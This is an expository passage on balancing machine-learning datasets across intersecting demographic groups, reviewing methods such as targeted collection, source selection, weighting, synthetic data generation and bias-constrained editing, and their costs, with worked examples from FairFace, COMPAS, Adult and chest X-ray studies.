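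Asudeh and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different proof, but it is incomplete. In the dataset they construct, each gap is a single value of a different attribute, so one new record with all those values would fill every gap. The proof works only if some rule forbids that record. Their program allows such rules, which they intended to exclude impossible people, such as pregnant men.

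### The five kinds of record for COMPAS

The search of the COMPAS criminal records had found 19 pairs of values with fewer than ten people. Asudeh and colleagues excluded the pairs that their rules ruled out, then asked the program how to fill the rest. It recommended five kinds of record:

- widowed people of "other races" over 60
- widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 39
- people over 60 with a "significant other"
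- divorced people of other races
- widowed people of other races

The last kind looks redundant, since everyone of the first kind also belongs to it. The second kind fills the gap for widowed Hispanic people, a group that needs eight more records to reach the minimum.

The list also shows that the method favours people who combine several rare values, and such people are hard to find. Widowed Hispanic people in their twenties and thirties with a criminal record, for example, are probably scarcer than older ones. A collector who knows roughly what each type costs to recruit can instead pick the type that fills the most gaps per dollar. The same limit on how far the result can fall short of the best then applies to cost.

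Collecting only the minimum needed to fill gaps can also create new links between attributes. If the company adds 20 darker-skinned women aged 60 or over, all photographed in dim light with their heads turned, a program may learn to associate older, darker-skinned faces with bad lighting. The company can detect such links by counting combinations of one more attribute than its target covers. They are easy to prevent because the photographer can change lighting and pose, unlike a person's age or skin tone. Each recruit can sit for several portraits, in bright and dim light, facing the camera and turned. The extra pictures fill gaps in lighting and pose, but they do not count as extra people.

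Recruitment may also leave quotas unfilled, and higher pay for rare groups attracts people who do not belong to them, as Sony found with FHIBE. Builders should recount after collecting the data and check the identities of recruits in the highest-paid groups.

### Taking examples from other datasets

Someone else may already have photographs of the people a dataset lacks. If one supplier charges $1 per portrait and 2% of its portraits show darker-skinned women, each portrait of a darker-skinned woman costs about $50. If another supplier charges $3 per portrait but 30% show darker-skinned women, each one costs about $10, a fifth as much.

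Choosing a source gets harder with several groups, because every purchase for one group also brings in people from the others. Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish (2021), in *Tailoring Data Source Distributions for Fairness-aware Data Integration*, study how to meet a quota for each group at the lowest cost. As Shahbazi and colleagues describe the method, the program chooses one source at a time, picking the one that minimizes the price of the next draw plus the expected cost of filling the quotas that remain after it. An exact calculation has to consider every possible combination of shortfalls. With four groups and a quota of 100 each, there are 101⁴ combinations, or about 104 million, so the exact method is practical only for small quotas.

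For two groups, a simple rule is to collect the scarcer group first. Suppose the company needs 300 pictures of women and 300 of men, and has two equally priced sources, one with 60% women and one with 10%. If it starts with the women, it takes about 500 pictures from the first source, which include 200 men, and another 111 from the second to get the other 100 men, for a total of about 611. If it starts with the men, it takes 333 pictures from the second source, which include only 33 women, and then 444 from the first, for a total of about 778.

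Changing the order in which a curator buys data doesn't help if the sources have too few of the people needed. *Achieving Representative Data via Convex Hull Feasibility Sampling Algorithms* (2022) describes a way to test, by sampling from sources whose make-up is unknown, whether any mixture of them can reach the shares the curator wants. The share of a group in a mixture is a weighted average of its shares in the sources, so sources with 10%, 30% and 40% women can't be combined into a dataset with 50% women unless the curator discards some of the men. To balance combinations of attributes, the test has to use the share of each combination, because a mixture with equal totals for each attribute can still lack a combination.

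Equal numbers are not always the best use of a budget either. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, give the example of a health survey in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. Measuring a patient's body mass index costs $1 at an urban clinic, where 80% of patients are active, and $2 at a rural clinic, where 25% are. The budget is $1,000. They compare plans by their effective sample size:

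effective sample size = n ÷ (q₁²/p₁ + q₂²/p₂ + …)

Here n is the number of people measured, q₁, q₂, … are each group's share of the population, and p₁, p₂, … are each group's share of the sample. The divisor is 1 when the two sets of shares agree and grows as they differ more. The researchers weight each group's average by its population share, so a lopsided sample does not distort the result.

| Plan | People measured | Active | Inactive | Effective sample size |
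|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban clinic only | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 346 |
| Rural clinic only | 500 | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| Best mixture | 576 | 228 | 348 | 529 |

The rural sample matches the state exactly, but the mixture of 152 urban and 424 rural patients does about 6% better. In this case, a sample that matches the population is nearly as good as the mixture.

The difference is larger for a collector who wants to know both groups equally well, which is closer to the aim of balancing. Harding and colleagues treat this case as a population split evenly between the groups. Applied to the two clinics, their formula gives about 600 urban and 200 rural patients, of whom 530 are active and 270 inactive. The effective sample size is about 715, against 647 for a plan with equal numbers of active and inactive patients, because active patients are so much easier to find.

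All of this assumes that members of a group are alike wherever they come from. Harding and colleagues state this assumption, but it is often false for photographs because each dataset has its own cameras, lighting and rules for choosing pictures. If all the darker-skinned women in a merged dataset come from one supplier, a program may learn to recognize that supplier's camera instead of their faces. Rolf and colleagues' skin-lesion program improved when they removed a source, so extra data can do harm. To check for this problem, a builder can train a small classifier to predict which source a picture came from, using only pictures of one group. If it predicts well, the sources differ in ways that the attribute list does not record. The builder can also test the finished program on members of the group from a source that supplied no training data.

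### Weighting and repeating the examples at hand

If no more examples are available, the builder can make the existing ones count for more by weighting or repeating them. FairFace's training set has 22 images of Middle Eastern women over 70, and an equal share among its 126 groups would be 688. Weighting multiplies the penalty for an error on each of the 22 images by 688/22, or about 31. Repeating puts about 31 copies of each image into the training data. Unlike raking, both methods can make all the groups count equally, because the builder sets the weight or number of copies for each group separately.

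Over one pass through the data, the two methods have nearly the same effect, but a weighted image causes one large correction to the program, while a repeated image causes many small ones. Very large weights can therefore make training unstable. Builders often mirror, crop or brighten the copies, which teaches the program to ignore such changes, but the group still has the same faces.

Neither method adds information. If none of the 22 women wears glasses, none of the 688 copies does. If two of the 22 labels are wrong, the program trains on about 62 mislabeled examples. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest also makes the groups equal, but it keeps only 126 × 22 = 2,772 images and discards almost 97% of the dataset.

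Weighting can still help, because a program trades off errors between groups, and weights change which groups' errors count most in training. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, found in simulations that weighting made a classifier both more accurate and more even-handed on a test set with equal groups. But even the smallest combination of group and outcome in their simulations had 1,000 examples. Weights are useful for a group that is outnumbered but large enough to learn from. If a group has only 22 images, the program may memorise them.

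When this fails, the program is much more accurate on the group's training images than on new members of the group. Copying images before dividing the data into training and test sets can hide this gap. With 31 copies of each picture, nearly every test picture also has a copy in the training set, so the program appears to recognise older Middle Eastern women almost perfectly. Copies in the test set also make the results look more certain than they are. For an error rate near 10%, 22 images give a margin of error of about 12.5 percentage points, but treating the copies as 688 separate images would wrongly shrink it to about 2.2.

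Wang and colleagues are also concerned about methods that adjust the weights automatically during training, because people may not want to let a program choose which individuals count for more or less.

### Learning from related groups

A program may be able to learn about Black women from Black men and white women, if the patterns it needs are the same in all three groups. To test this on their census data, Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on one group at a time, with the same number of examples each time, and tested it on Black women. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

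| Outcome to predict | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| Public health insurance | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| Long commute | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

For income, it made no clear difference whose records the network was trained on, so a shortage of Black women in the training data would do little harm. For the other two outcomes, the network did best when it was trained on Black women's records.

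In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues found the mixture of white women's and Black men's records that worked best for Black women, then replaced some of it with Black women's records while keeping the total the same. The replacement brought little improvement for health insurance, so the two related groups together could substitute for Black women. It did help for commuting, so Black women's records contained information that neither related group could supply. The researchers call these results somewhat noisy, and several of the differences in the table are within the margins of error.

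The method needs almost no extra resources when it works, but testing whether it works takes plenty of data on the group in question. Wang and colleagues could test it because the California census surveys include many Black women. A builder with 22 images has to assume the similarity without testing it.

Filling in for Black women with data on Black men and white women assumes that being a Black woman involves nothing beyond the two separate attributes, and Crenshaw argued that it may. Wang and colleagues warn that relying too much on the method would defeat the purpose of studying combined groups, and that a pattern in the data "in no way implies societal structure". They also note that groups sharing an attribute, such as gay men and gay women, may have little in common in their data. Their measure leaves out how common the outcome is in each group, so a program that ranks Black women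 correctly can still set the wrong cut-off for them.

### Generating X-rays of absent groups

Image generators can add pictures of underrepresented groups to a dataset, but most were trained on data with the same gaps. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a public collection of chest X-rays, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have only 47 to 92 training images each, from 26 to 48 patients. If a generator depicts these groups inaccurately, a classifier trained on its images learns those errors about the patients it was supposed to serve better.

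CompDiff is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Users describe the medical findings in words but enter age, sex and race separately. The model converts each of these into its own set of numbers and is trained so that each attribute can be recovered from the signal that guides the picture. It can then combine "over 80", "male" and "Asian" even if its training data included no X-ray of an Asian man over 80. Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with RoentGen-v2, which takes age, sex and race as part of the written description, and FairDiffusion, which also adjusts how much each group counts in training.

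For the main test, they removed the eight rarest combinations from the training data and trained each generator three times without them, then did the same with the next eight rarest. They compared each generator's pictures with real X-rays of the absent groups, measuring the distance between the two sets of images using features extracted by a network trained on medical scans. CompDiff had the lowest average distance for all 16 combinations. Its lead over RoentGen-v2 was clear, but its average lead over FairDiffusion was about half as large, with an uncertainty range that just includes zero.

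Two radiologists also rated the images without knowing where they came from.

| Source | Realism (1 to 5) | Match with the described findings (−2 to +2) | Chosen as most realistic in its set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 | 48% |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 | 37% |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 | 7% |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 | 92% |

CompDiff's images showed the described disease better than both rivals' images did, but were barely more realistic than FairDiffusion's. The radiologists still picked out the real X-ray in 11 of the 12 sets that contained one. They did not judge whether a picture looked like a patient of the requested age, sex and race. Software assessed this on a wider set of images, and CompDiff scored slightly lower than the other two on race and age, though the differences could be due to chance.

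The classifier results are encouraging, but they do not show whether any classifier improved on the 16 absent combinations, because Ibrahim and colleagues broke the gains down by sex, race and age separately. To compare the image generators, they trained disease classifiers only on generated X-rays and tested them on real ones. The AUC was 72% with CompDiff's images, 69% with RoentGen-v2's and 68% with FairDiffusion's. The classifiers wrongly reported no disease for 40%, 46% and 44% of sick patients respectively. In a second comparison, classifiers learned from generated images first and real ones afterwards, and CompDiff's images gave better results than RoentGen-v2's in 40 of 48 set-ups. Mixing real and generated images in the same training run gave no consistent advantage.

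Ibrahim and colleagues also tried generated images as test data. They estimated one classifier's AUC for combinations of attributes from a small real test set and from generated images, then compared both estimates with the AUC on a much larger real set. On the nine rarest combinations, which had 6 to 47 real test images each, the estimates from the small real set were off by 7.4 points on average and those from CompDiff's images by 2.3. On the nine most common, the errors were 1.0 point with the small real set and 3.8 with CompDiff's images.

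An auditor should be careful with this result. In a different comparison, the estimate of the classifier's overall rate of missed disease from CompDiff's images was off by 9.7 points, which is larger than many of the gaps auditors look for. Generating more images narrows the uncertainty range but doesn't remove such an error. The researchers knew how accurate the generated test was only because they also had a large test set of real images, and they recommend using real patients for final validation.

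Wang and colleagues write that altering images of faces to create members of under-represented groups can resemble blackface, an objection that does not apply to X-rays. They leave open whether such images would be acceptable if only a program processed them, or if using them spared under-represented groups from intrusive data collection.

### Building small groups from their parents

In *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024) create new examples as lists of numbers rather than as pictures. They first convert each text or photograph into such a list with an existing network. To make an example of an African American man under 45, they draw one example from each of three parent groups: African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45. They then combine the three lists, using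 a learned weight for either each parent or each position in the list. They adjust the weights until the results resemble both the small group and its parents. All groups share the same weights, because the small ones have too little data to learn separate weights.

The researchers trained classifiers on the original and generated examples, with equal numbers for each group. On tweets labelled for hate speech, the false positive rate for the worst-served group fell from 46% to 36%, while accuracy, averaged over the two classes, stayed at 81%. On texts about patients' anxiety, the worst group's rate fell from 51% to 35%, and accuracy fell from 63% to 60%. The best-served groups improved too, so the method did not increase fairness by treating everyone worse.

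It is less clear that the parent groups were the reason for the improvement. As a control, the researchers built examples for each group from people who shared none of its attributes, for example using women, African Americans and people over 45 to make European American men under 45. On tweets, their unfairness score, where lower is better, was 0.46 with no generated data, 0.27 with the real parents and 0.29 with the unrelated groups. On the anxiety texts, the scores were 0.52, 0.39 and 0.40. Most of the benefit apparently came from training on varied mixtures in equal numbers, regardless of which groups were mixed. On celebrity photographs, the real parents gained an advantage over the unrelated groups as the researchers added more attributes.

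Maheshwari and colleagues checked the quality of the generated data by training another classifier to tell it from real data. The classifier was right 52% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they ran this test on each dataset as a whole, so poor examples for small groups could have gone unnoticed. They also found that a more complex generator could make examples almost impossible to tell from real ones, but the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was worse. They suspect that closer imitation also copies the biases of the original data.

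### How many examples to generate

Dataset builders who generate data usually add enough examples to bring every group up to the size of the largest. Ma and colleagues found that other amounts can work better. They wanted to narrow the gap in true positive rate between two groups, A and B. Combining the two groups with a yes-or-no outcome gives four cells. In one simulation, the cells had 2,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, so making them equal would require 1,000 new examples in the first and 2,000 in the third.

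Their alternative starts with no generated data and tries small changes to one cell at a time. It retrains the classifier after each change and measures both the gap and the accuracy on real examples that were set aside. It keeps the change that narrows the gap most, as long as accuracy stays within one percentage point of its starting value, and stops when no change helps enough. The table gives averages over 200 runs. SMOTE, an older technique, creates a new record by taking a point between two similar real ones.

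| Method | Gap between groups (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28.0 | 61.9 |
| Equal cells, by weighting | 23.6 | 73.5 |
| Equal cells, by SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6 |
| Chosen amounts, by weighting | 16.7 | 73.1 |
| Chosen amounts, by SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3 |

Choosing the amounts narrowed the gap more than switching from weighting to SMOTE. Ma and colleagues show that with perfect generated data and unlimited examples, generating is equivalent to weighting, so any advantage of generating has to come from new combinations of features or from outside knowledge built into the generator. On the COMPAS records, divided by sex, the chosen amounts again gave a smaller gap than equal cells. After the researchers adjusted each group's cut-off score to meet a fairness limit, classifiers trained on equal cells sometimes predicted worse than those trained on the original data.

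Equal cells can still leave a performance gap between groups because equal counts don't make the groups equally easy to classify. Generating the most examples for the smallest group also has a drawback. In Ma and colleagues' theory, the generator's errors matter in proportion to the share of each cell it supplies. Increasing FairFace's 22 images of older Middle Eastern women to 688 would make 97% of that group artificial, and the generator would have the fewest real examples of that group to learn from. Ma and colleagues' results became unstable when they cut a cell to a few dozen examples.

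They have not extended the method to combined groups. Doing so would also require a lot of computation, because testing two changes to each of 72 cells with three rounds of validation takes 432 training runs for a single step of the search.

### Testing generated data on real people

Generated examples of a group are useful only if they help the program do better on real members of that group. To test this, the builder should set aside some real members before training the generator, and keep every picture of those people out of the training data for both the generator and the program. The builder should then train the program with and without the generated examples and test both versions on those people. Testing a third version, trained by weighting the real examples instead, shows whether generating examples improves results in ways that weighting does not.

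Both versions are tested on the same pictures, so the builder can compare them using only the pictures that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the generated examples correct 12 errors and cause four new ones. If the examples made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that they help. The builder should also repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same data can differ by a few errors.

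Tests for realism are also useful if they cover each group separately. If a classifier can easily tell generated examples of older Middle Eastern women from real ones, the generated examples are flawed, even if the classifier cannot tell generated from real across the whole dataset. Builders can also test the generator as Ibrahim and colleagues did, by removing a large group from the data, generating replacements and comparing them with the real examples. A generator that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a group with few real examples, though passing does not guarantee success there.

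None of this works with 22 images, because setting aside half of them for testing leaves only 11. Estimating an error rate near 10% to within five points takes about 138 real people. A builder with a small recruiting budget should therefore spend it on test data first and use the cheaper remedies for training.

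## What is given up when many attributes are balanced at once

A builder can make groups equal by discarding images, repeating them or collecting more. Discarding requires no new images, but every group must shrink to the size of the smallest, and each added attribute usually makes the smallest group smaller. The table shows how many of FairFace's 86,744 training images would remain after cutting every group to the size of the smallest.

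| Attributes balanced | Groups | Smallest group | Images kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 40,758 | 81,516 | 94% |
| Race | 7 | 9,216 | 64,512 | 74% |
| Race and gender | 14 | 2,847 | 39,858 | 46% |
| Age | 9 | 842 | 7,578 | 9% |
| Race, gender and age | 126 | 22 | 2,772 | 3% |

Balancing age accounts for most of the lost images, because FairFace has so few people over 70. Balancing only race and gender would keep 14 times as many images as balancing all three attributes.

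Repeating images keeps all the data, but bringing every group up to the 2,972 images of the largest takes 374,472 images, 77% of them duplicates. Each pass through the data includes every picture of a Middle Eastern woman over 70 about 135 times and every picture of a White woman in her twenties once. A pass also takes more than four times as long as before.

### What uneven weights cost

Weighting also keeps every image, but uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which the health survey example calculated from group shares. It can also be calculated from the weights of individual examples:

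effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The dataset from the raking example has 400 lighter-skinned women, 50 darker-skinned women, 250 lighter-skinned men and 300 darker-skinned men. To make each group count as 250, the builder gives each portrait a weight of 0.625, 5, 1 or 0.83 respectively. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 156 + 1,250 + 250 + 208, or about 1,865. Two-thirds of that second total comes from the 50 darker-skinned women. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,865, or 536, so an average over the weighted portraits is about as reliable as one over 536 portraits drawn equally from the four groups.

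| Method | Weight of each darker-skinned woman | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1,000 |
| Raking until the gender and skin-tone totals are equal | 2.4 | 840 |
| Weighting until all four groups are equal | 5 | 536 |
| Cutting every group to 50 portraits | 1 | 200 |

Equalizing totals reduces the effective sample size much less than equalizing cells here, because raking leaves darker-skinned women at less than half of an equal share. Weighting also reduces it far less than discarding data. But no method in the table improves the estimate for darker-skinned women, because the weights within that group are all the same and its effective sample size stays at 50.

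The formula is exact for averages when results vary equally in every group. For training a model it is only a rough guide, though a similar effect occurs. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, cite earlier findings that very uneven weights can make neural networks less accurate. They argue that a builder who wants to match a population should usually weight the data only part of the way to that population's shares.

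Their example is a health program trained on data in which a minority is 10% of patients, though it is 30% of the region that the program will serve. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in the data. If the minority's total weight stays at 10%, the program learns the wrong mixture, but the effective sample size is 1,000. With a weight of 20% it is 900, with 25% it is 800, and with the full 30% it falls to 692. The best weight lies somewhere between the two shares:

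best weight = (1 − γ) × 30% + γ × 10%

The best value of γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is larger when the minority has few examples, because heavy weights on them add a lot of noise. It is also larger when the two groups are alike, because the wrong mixture then does little harm. In a very large dataset γ is close to 0, and full weighting is best. Asiaee and Aryan suggest choosing γ by testing several values on data held back from training.

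The argument covers two groups and fairly simple models, and is about minimizing average error across the population. It gives no reason to limit balancing if the dataset builder cares mainly about the minority group's error rate.

The mix of groups in the training data affects how much accuracy a fairness method appears to lose. If the data has too few minority patients, the method may raise overall accuracy only because it happens to give them more weight. Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend correcting the group shares first and using the result as the baseline for fairness methods. When they did this in their experiments, the apparent accuracy gains from fairness methods disappeared.

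### The price of fairness

Collecting or buying data costs money, so a dataset builder may accept some imbalance to spend less. Scarone, Viola and Miller (2026), in *Data Bias Mitigation under Coverage Constraints & The Price of Fairness*, calculate the smallest change to a dataset that brings its bias within a chosen tolerance. They call this change the price of fairness.

By bias they mean a difference in outcomes between groups, not in the number of people. For a group and an outcome, such as women and a high income,

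bias = 1 − (share of the group with the outcome ÷ share of the whole dataset with it)

A value of 0.2 means the group has 20% fewer high incomes than it would at the whole dataset's rate. A negative value means it has more. The measure works for combined groups, and it ignores group size, so a group of three people can have a bias of zero.

*A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, gives the example of a bank that wants to train a loan program on Adult, a collection of US census records. In the version used in the paper, 1,179 of 10,771 women (10.9%) and 6,662 of 21,790 men (30.6%) earn more than $50,000. Overall, 24.1% do, so the bias is 0.55 for women and −0.27 for men. The bank will only add or delete records of real people, because changing somebody's income or gender would make the record false.

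These counts determine how many high-income women the bank would have to add for each tolerance. With only two groups, adding these records requires the fewest changes if each addition or deletion counts as one change.

| Largest bias allowed | High-income women to add |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,045 |
| 0.05 | 2,585 |
| 0.10 | 2,186 |
| 0.15 | 1,836 |
| 0.20 | 1,523 |

The first five points of tolerance save 460 records and the last five save 313. In the example, the bank can find only 3,000 high-income women, so adding them alone cannot remove all the bias. It could also add 4,500 low-income men, which would lower the proportion of men with high incomes and cut the number of high-income women it needs to 2,077.

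With more groups there are too many possible plans to compare by hand, so Scarone and colleagues use an integer program, a standard method for finding the best whole-number solution that meets a list of conditions. The program finds how many records to add or delete for each combination of group and outcome so that every bias stays within the tolerance, every combination keeps a minimum number of records, and the plan stays within budget. The user chooses what to minimize, such as the number of changes or their total cost.

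In one example, Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, divides all 48,842 Adult records by sex and race. Non-white women start with a bias of 0.70. With a tolerance of 0.05, the program must add 4,201 new records if it can't delete any. If it can also delete records, it removes 1,059 high-income men and adds 1,599 new records, 62% fewer.

Deletions help because they lower the overall share of high incomes that the other groups must reach, but the size of this saving does not fit the data. If women and men have the same shares of high incomes as in the smaller version, adding 1,599 high-income women would raise the women's share only to about 19%, while the men's would still be about 28% after the deletions. Women would then have a bias of about 0.24, far outside the tolerance. Either the real saving is smaller or the example leaves out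 a condition.

The choice of what to minimize can matter more than the tolerance. When Scarone asked for the smallest possible dataset with no minimum counts, the program cut a credit card dataset to as few as 24 people. This met the fairness condition but left too little data to learn from, and the accuracy of models trained on it collapsed. Training on the adjusted data generally preserved accuracy across five kinds of classifier and three datasets.

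Relaxing the balance requirement can also reduce what is given up more abruptly than it did in the bank's case. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) divides a numerical attribute, such as credit amount, into bands that each have a similar mix of groups. On a set of German credit records, the band sizes changed a lot from the originals at a tolerance of 1%, but much less at slightly looser tolerances. A dataset builder can therefore avoid much of this change by testing a few tolerances before requiring exact balance.

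### How a small selection grows with the number of groups

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Stratified Fair Range Summaries*, measure a different trade-off. They pick a small set of records, called a summary, to stand in for a large dataset in searches. A range is a set of records such as people aged 30 to 50 who work 35 to 45 hours a week. The summary must contain at least one record from every range that holds at least 10% of the data, and it must contain each group in a prescribed share.

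An older method draws records at random, then adds more until each group's share is right. Zhou and colleagues first fix how many records to take from each group, then draw within the groups. They tested both methods on Adult and the COMPAS criminal records, adding attributes one at a time and keeping each group's share the same as in the full data.

| Dataset | Groups | Random draw, then additions | Numbers fixed first |
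|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 109 | 102 |
| Adult | 107 | 1,482 | 409 |
| COMPAS | 6 | 168 | 102 |
| COMPAS | 40 | 300 | 102 |

Under the older method, the summary grows quickly because of rare groups. If a group is 0.1% of the data and the random draw includes two of its members, the summary needs about 2,000 records for two to be the right share. Fixing the number of records from each group first avoids this, but the summary must still be large enough to give every group at least one record, which explains the 409. Zhou and colleagues merged groups of fewer than 50 people into "Other", so the true number of combinations was higher.

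The summary's size also depends on how far the prescribed shares are from the groups' actual shares of the data. Zhou and colleagues measure this distance by Γ, the largest ratio of any group's actual share to its prescribed share. In a test on artificial data, the summary needed 48, 80, 160 and 320 records for Γ of 1, 2, 4 and 8. They also proved that in the worst case no method can avoid growth in proportion to Γ.

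For equal groups, Γ is the largest group's share multiplied by the number of groups. The largest group in FairFace, white women in their twenties, is 3.4% of the dataset, so with 126 equal groups Γ is 4.3. In the worst case, an equal summary would then have to be about four times as large as a proportional one. The proof applies to summaries that need only one record from each range. It does not cover training sets, which need many more.

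### When balanced data still gives a bad model

A builder who accepts these losses may still gain little. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared methods for reducing bias on seven image datasets, each with two groups, such as women and men. They first tuned ordinary training carefully, so that no method would look good only because ordinary training was badly set up. Resampling the training data to even out the groups improved results for both groups on only two of the seven datasets. It lowered accuracy for both groups on another two and widened the gap between them on two more. The changes were small, at most about two percentage points for the worse-off group.

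RandAugment, which randomly alters training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, helped both groups on all seven datasets. It needs no group labels, so a builder can reasonably try it before balancing anything.

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) investigated why balancing sometimes works and sometimes fails. They balanced an attribute against the correct answer, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. For a program that detects blond hair, for instance, this means that the proportion of blond people in the dataset is the same among women and men.

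In the first experiments, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Each image had a strip of red or blue noise added at the top, and the strip's colour was linked to the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are for test images whose added marks had no link to the answer.

| Training data | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy with no link | Worst group with no link |
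|---|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the answer | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Colour and answer balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Balanced, with a second mark linked to both | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Balanced, with a colour that also depends on the digit | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

Balancing worked well when colour was the only misleading clue. In the third row, Schrouff and colleagues also put a green cross in the left or right corner, and its position was linked to both the answer and the colour. When they balanced only the colour, the network learned to rely on the cross.

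The fourth row shows a harder problem. The researchers balanced the answer with a hidden factor, but the colour depended on both. Even with all four combinations equally common, one colour appeared only on one class of digits, and two thirds of the digits in the other colour belonged to the other class. Colour was therefore still a useful clue, and the network got every image wrong in one of the four groups, probably the one where colour was misleading. A similar problem could arise in photographs if skin tone and lighting together determine how bright a face looks, because balancing those two labels does not stop a program from using brightness.

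Balancing can also create a link that was not there before. In another experiment, researchers used a program to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful, and they altered common words such as "the" to create a marker linked to helpfulness. Suppose good writing and marker A both go with helpful reviews. Then the helpful reviews with marker B must tend to be better written than those with marker A. Balancing gives the helpful reviews with marker B more weight, so marker B becomes a sign of good writing.

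The balanced program was right 58.3% of the time when the marker had no link to the rating, compared with 55.8% for one trained on equal numbers of high and low ratings. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 9.2% to 39.9%. But penalizing the program for predictions that depended on the marker worked better on the unbalanced data. Adding the penalty after balancing gave lower accuracy, because it also removed useful information about the writing. A builder who combines two remedies should therefore also test each one alone.

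In a more realistic test, Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which about half of the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. Balancing the training data raised accuracy on balanced test data from 79.1% to 83.9%, and accuracy for the worst-performing group from 31.4% to 67.4%. That group was still more than 16 points below the average, and its results varied by about nine points between runs. Starting from a network trained on other photographs raised the group's accuracy only to 72.6%. The researchers suspect that other attributes, which they had not balanced, were also linked to hair colour.

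Those attributes can be added to the list, but no list is complete. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes the same difficulty with models that rely on misleading clues, or shortcuts. It reports that Li and colleagues found in 2023 that correcting one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. They named this after Whac-a-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. The green cross in the digit experiment behaves in much the same way.

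### Extra attributes can compete

Adding attributes can even weaken the balance that the builder cares about most. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, on a billion pairs each. They compared the original data with two balanced versions of it. One had equal numbers of men and women and no link between gender and occupation. The other also removed links between gender and related things suggested by a language model, such as computers and briefcases, because a model might still associate pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and it has learned elsewhere to associate machines with men.

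The longer list helped when pictures contained no evidence of gender, where a fair model should prefer neither "man" nor "woman". But it did worse than the simpler version on the association between gender and occupation, though both versions did better than the original data on the tests of occupation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the longer list did worse because the method could not meet all the conditions at once. This evidence comes from one method of choosing weights, and a dataset builder could set a method to meet the most important conditions first.

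Balancing also made the models better at sorting pictures into categories and worse at finding the right caption for a picture, apparently because it changed the proportion of pictures with people. Better data and a newer design made up for the loss. With both, the model found the right caption among its top five choices 87% of the time, compared with 86% without balancing.

### Balancing away the answer

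Too much balancing can remove what a program is supposed to learn. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this with tiny examples from language. The first training set consists of the positive phrases "very good" and "not bad" and the negative phrases "very bad" and "not good". Each word appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the answer. But a program can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good".

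One could also balance pairs of words by adding a negative example of "very good" and a positive one of "not good". Then every phrase appears with both answers, and there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that balancing too few features leaves misleading clues, while balancing all of them removes the meaning along with the clues. They leave open whether balancing some number in between would work well.

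Their argument applies when a builder balances features against the correct answer. Having equal numbers of people in each combination of skin tone and gender doesn't by itself remove any useful clue. Balancing can remove useful clues when an attribute on the list is part of what the program should recognise. For a program that estimates age, balancing age against grey hair would require as many grey-haired people in their twenties as in their seventies. The program would then be less likely to mistake young people with grey hair for old ones, but worse at judging age in general.

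### Equal groups or population shares

A compromise between equal groups and population shares often serves two purposes at once. Suppose the company wants to test its program on 1,000 portraits from the population in the first section, which is 47% lighter-skinned women, 47% lighter-skinned men, 3% darker-skinned women and 3% darker-skinned men. It wants to estimate the error rates for the whole population and for darker-skinned women, both of which are near 10%. The table compares three ways to divide the portraits among the four groups. To estimate the error rate for the whole population, the company weights each group's results by its true share of the population.

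| Portraits in each lighter group | Portraits in each darker group | Margin of error for darker-skinned women | Effective sample size for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 30 | 11 points | 1,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 6 points | 891 |
| 250 | 250 | 4 points | 564 |

Increasing the number of darker-skinned women from 30 to 100 nearly halves the margin of error and reduces the effective sample size by about a tenth. Adding another 150 narrows the margin by only two points and shrinks the effective sample size by another third. Making the groups equal is worth that loss only if the company cares about the two error rates equally, or mainly wants to compare the groups.

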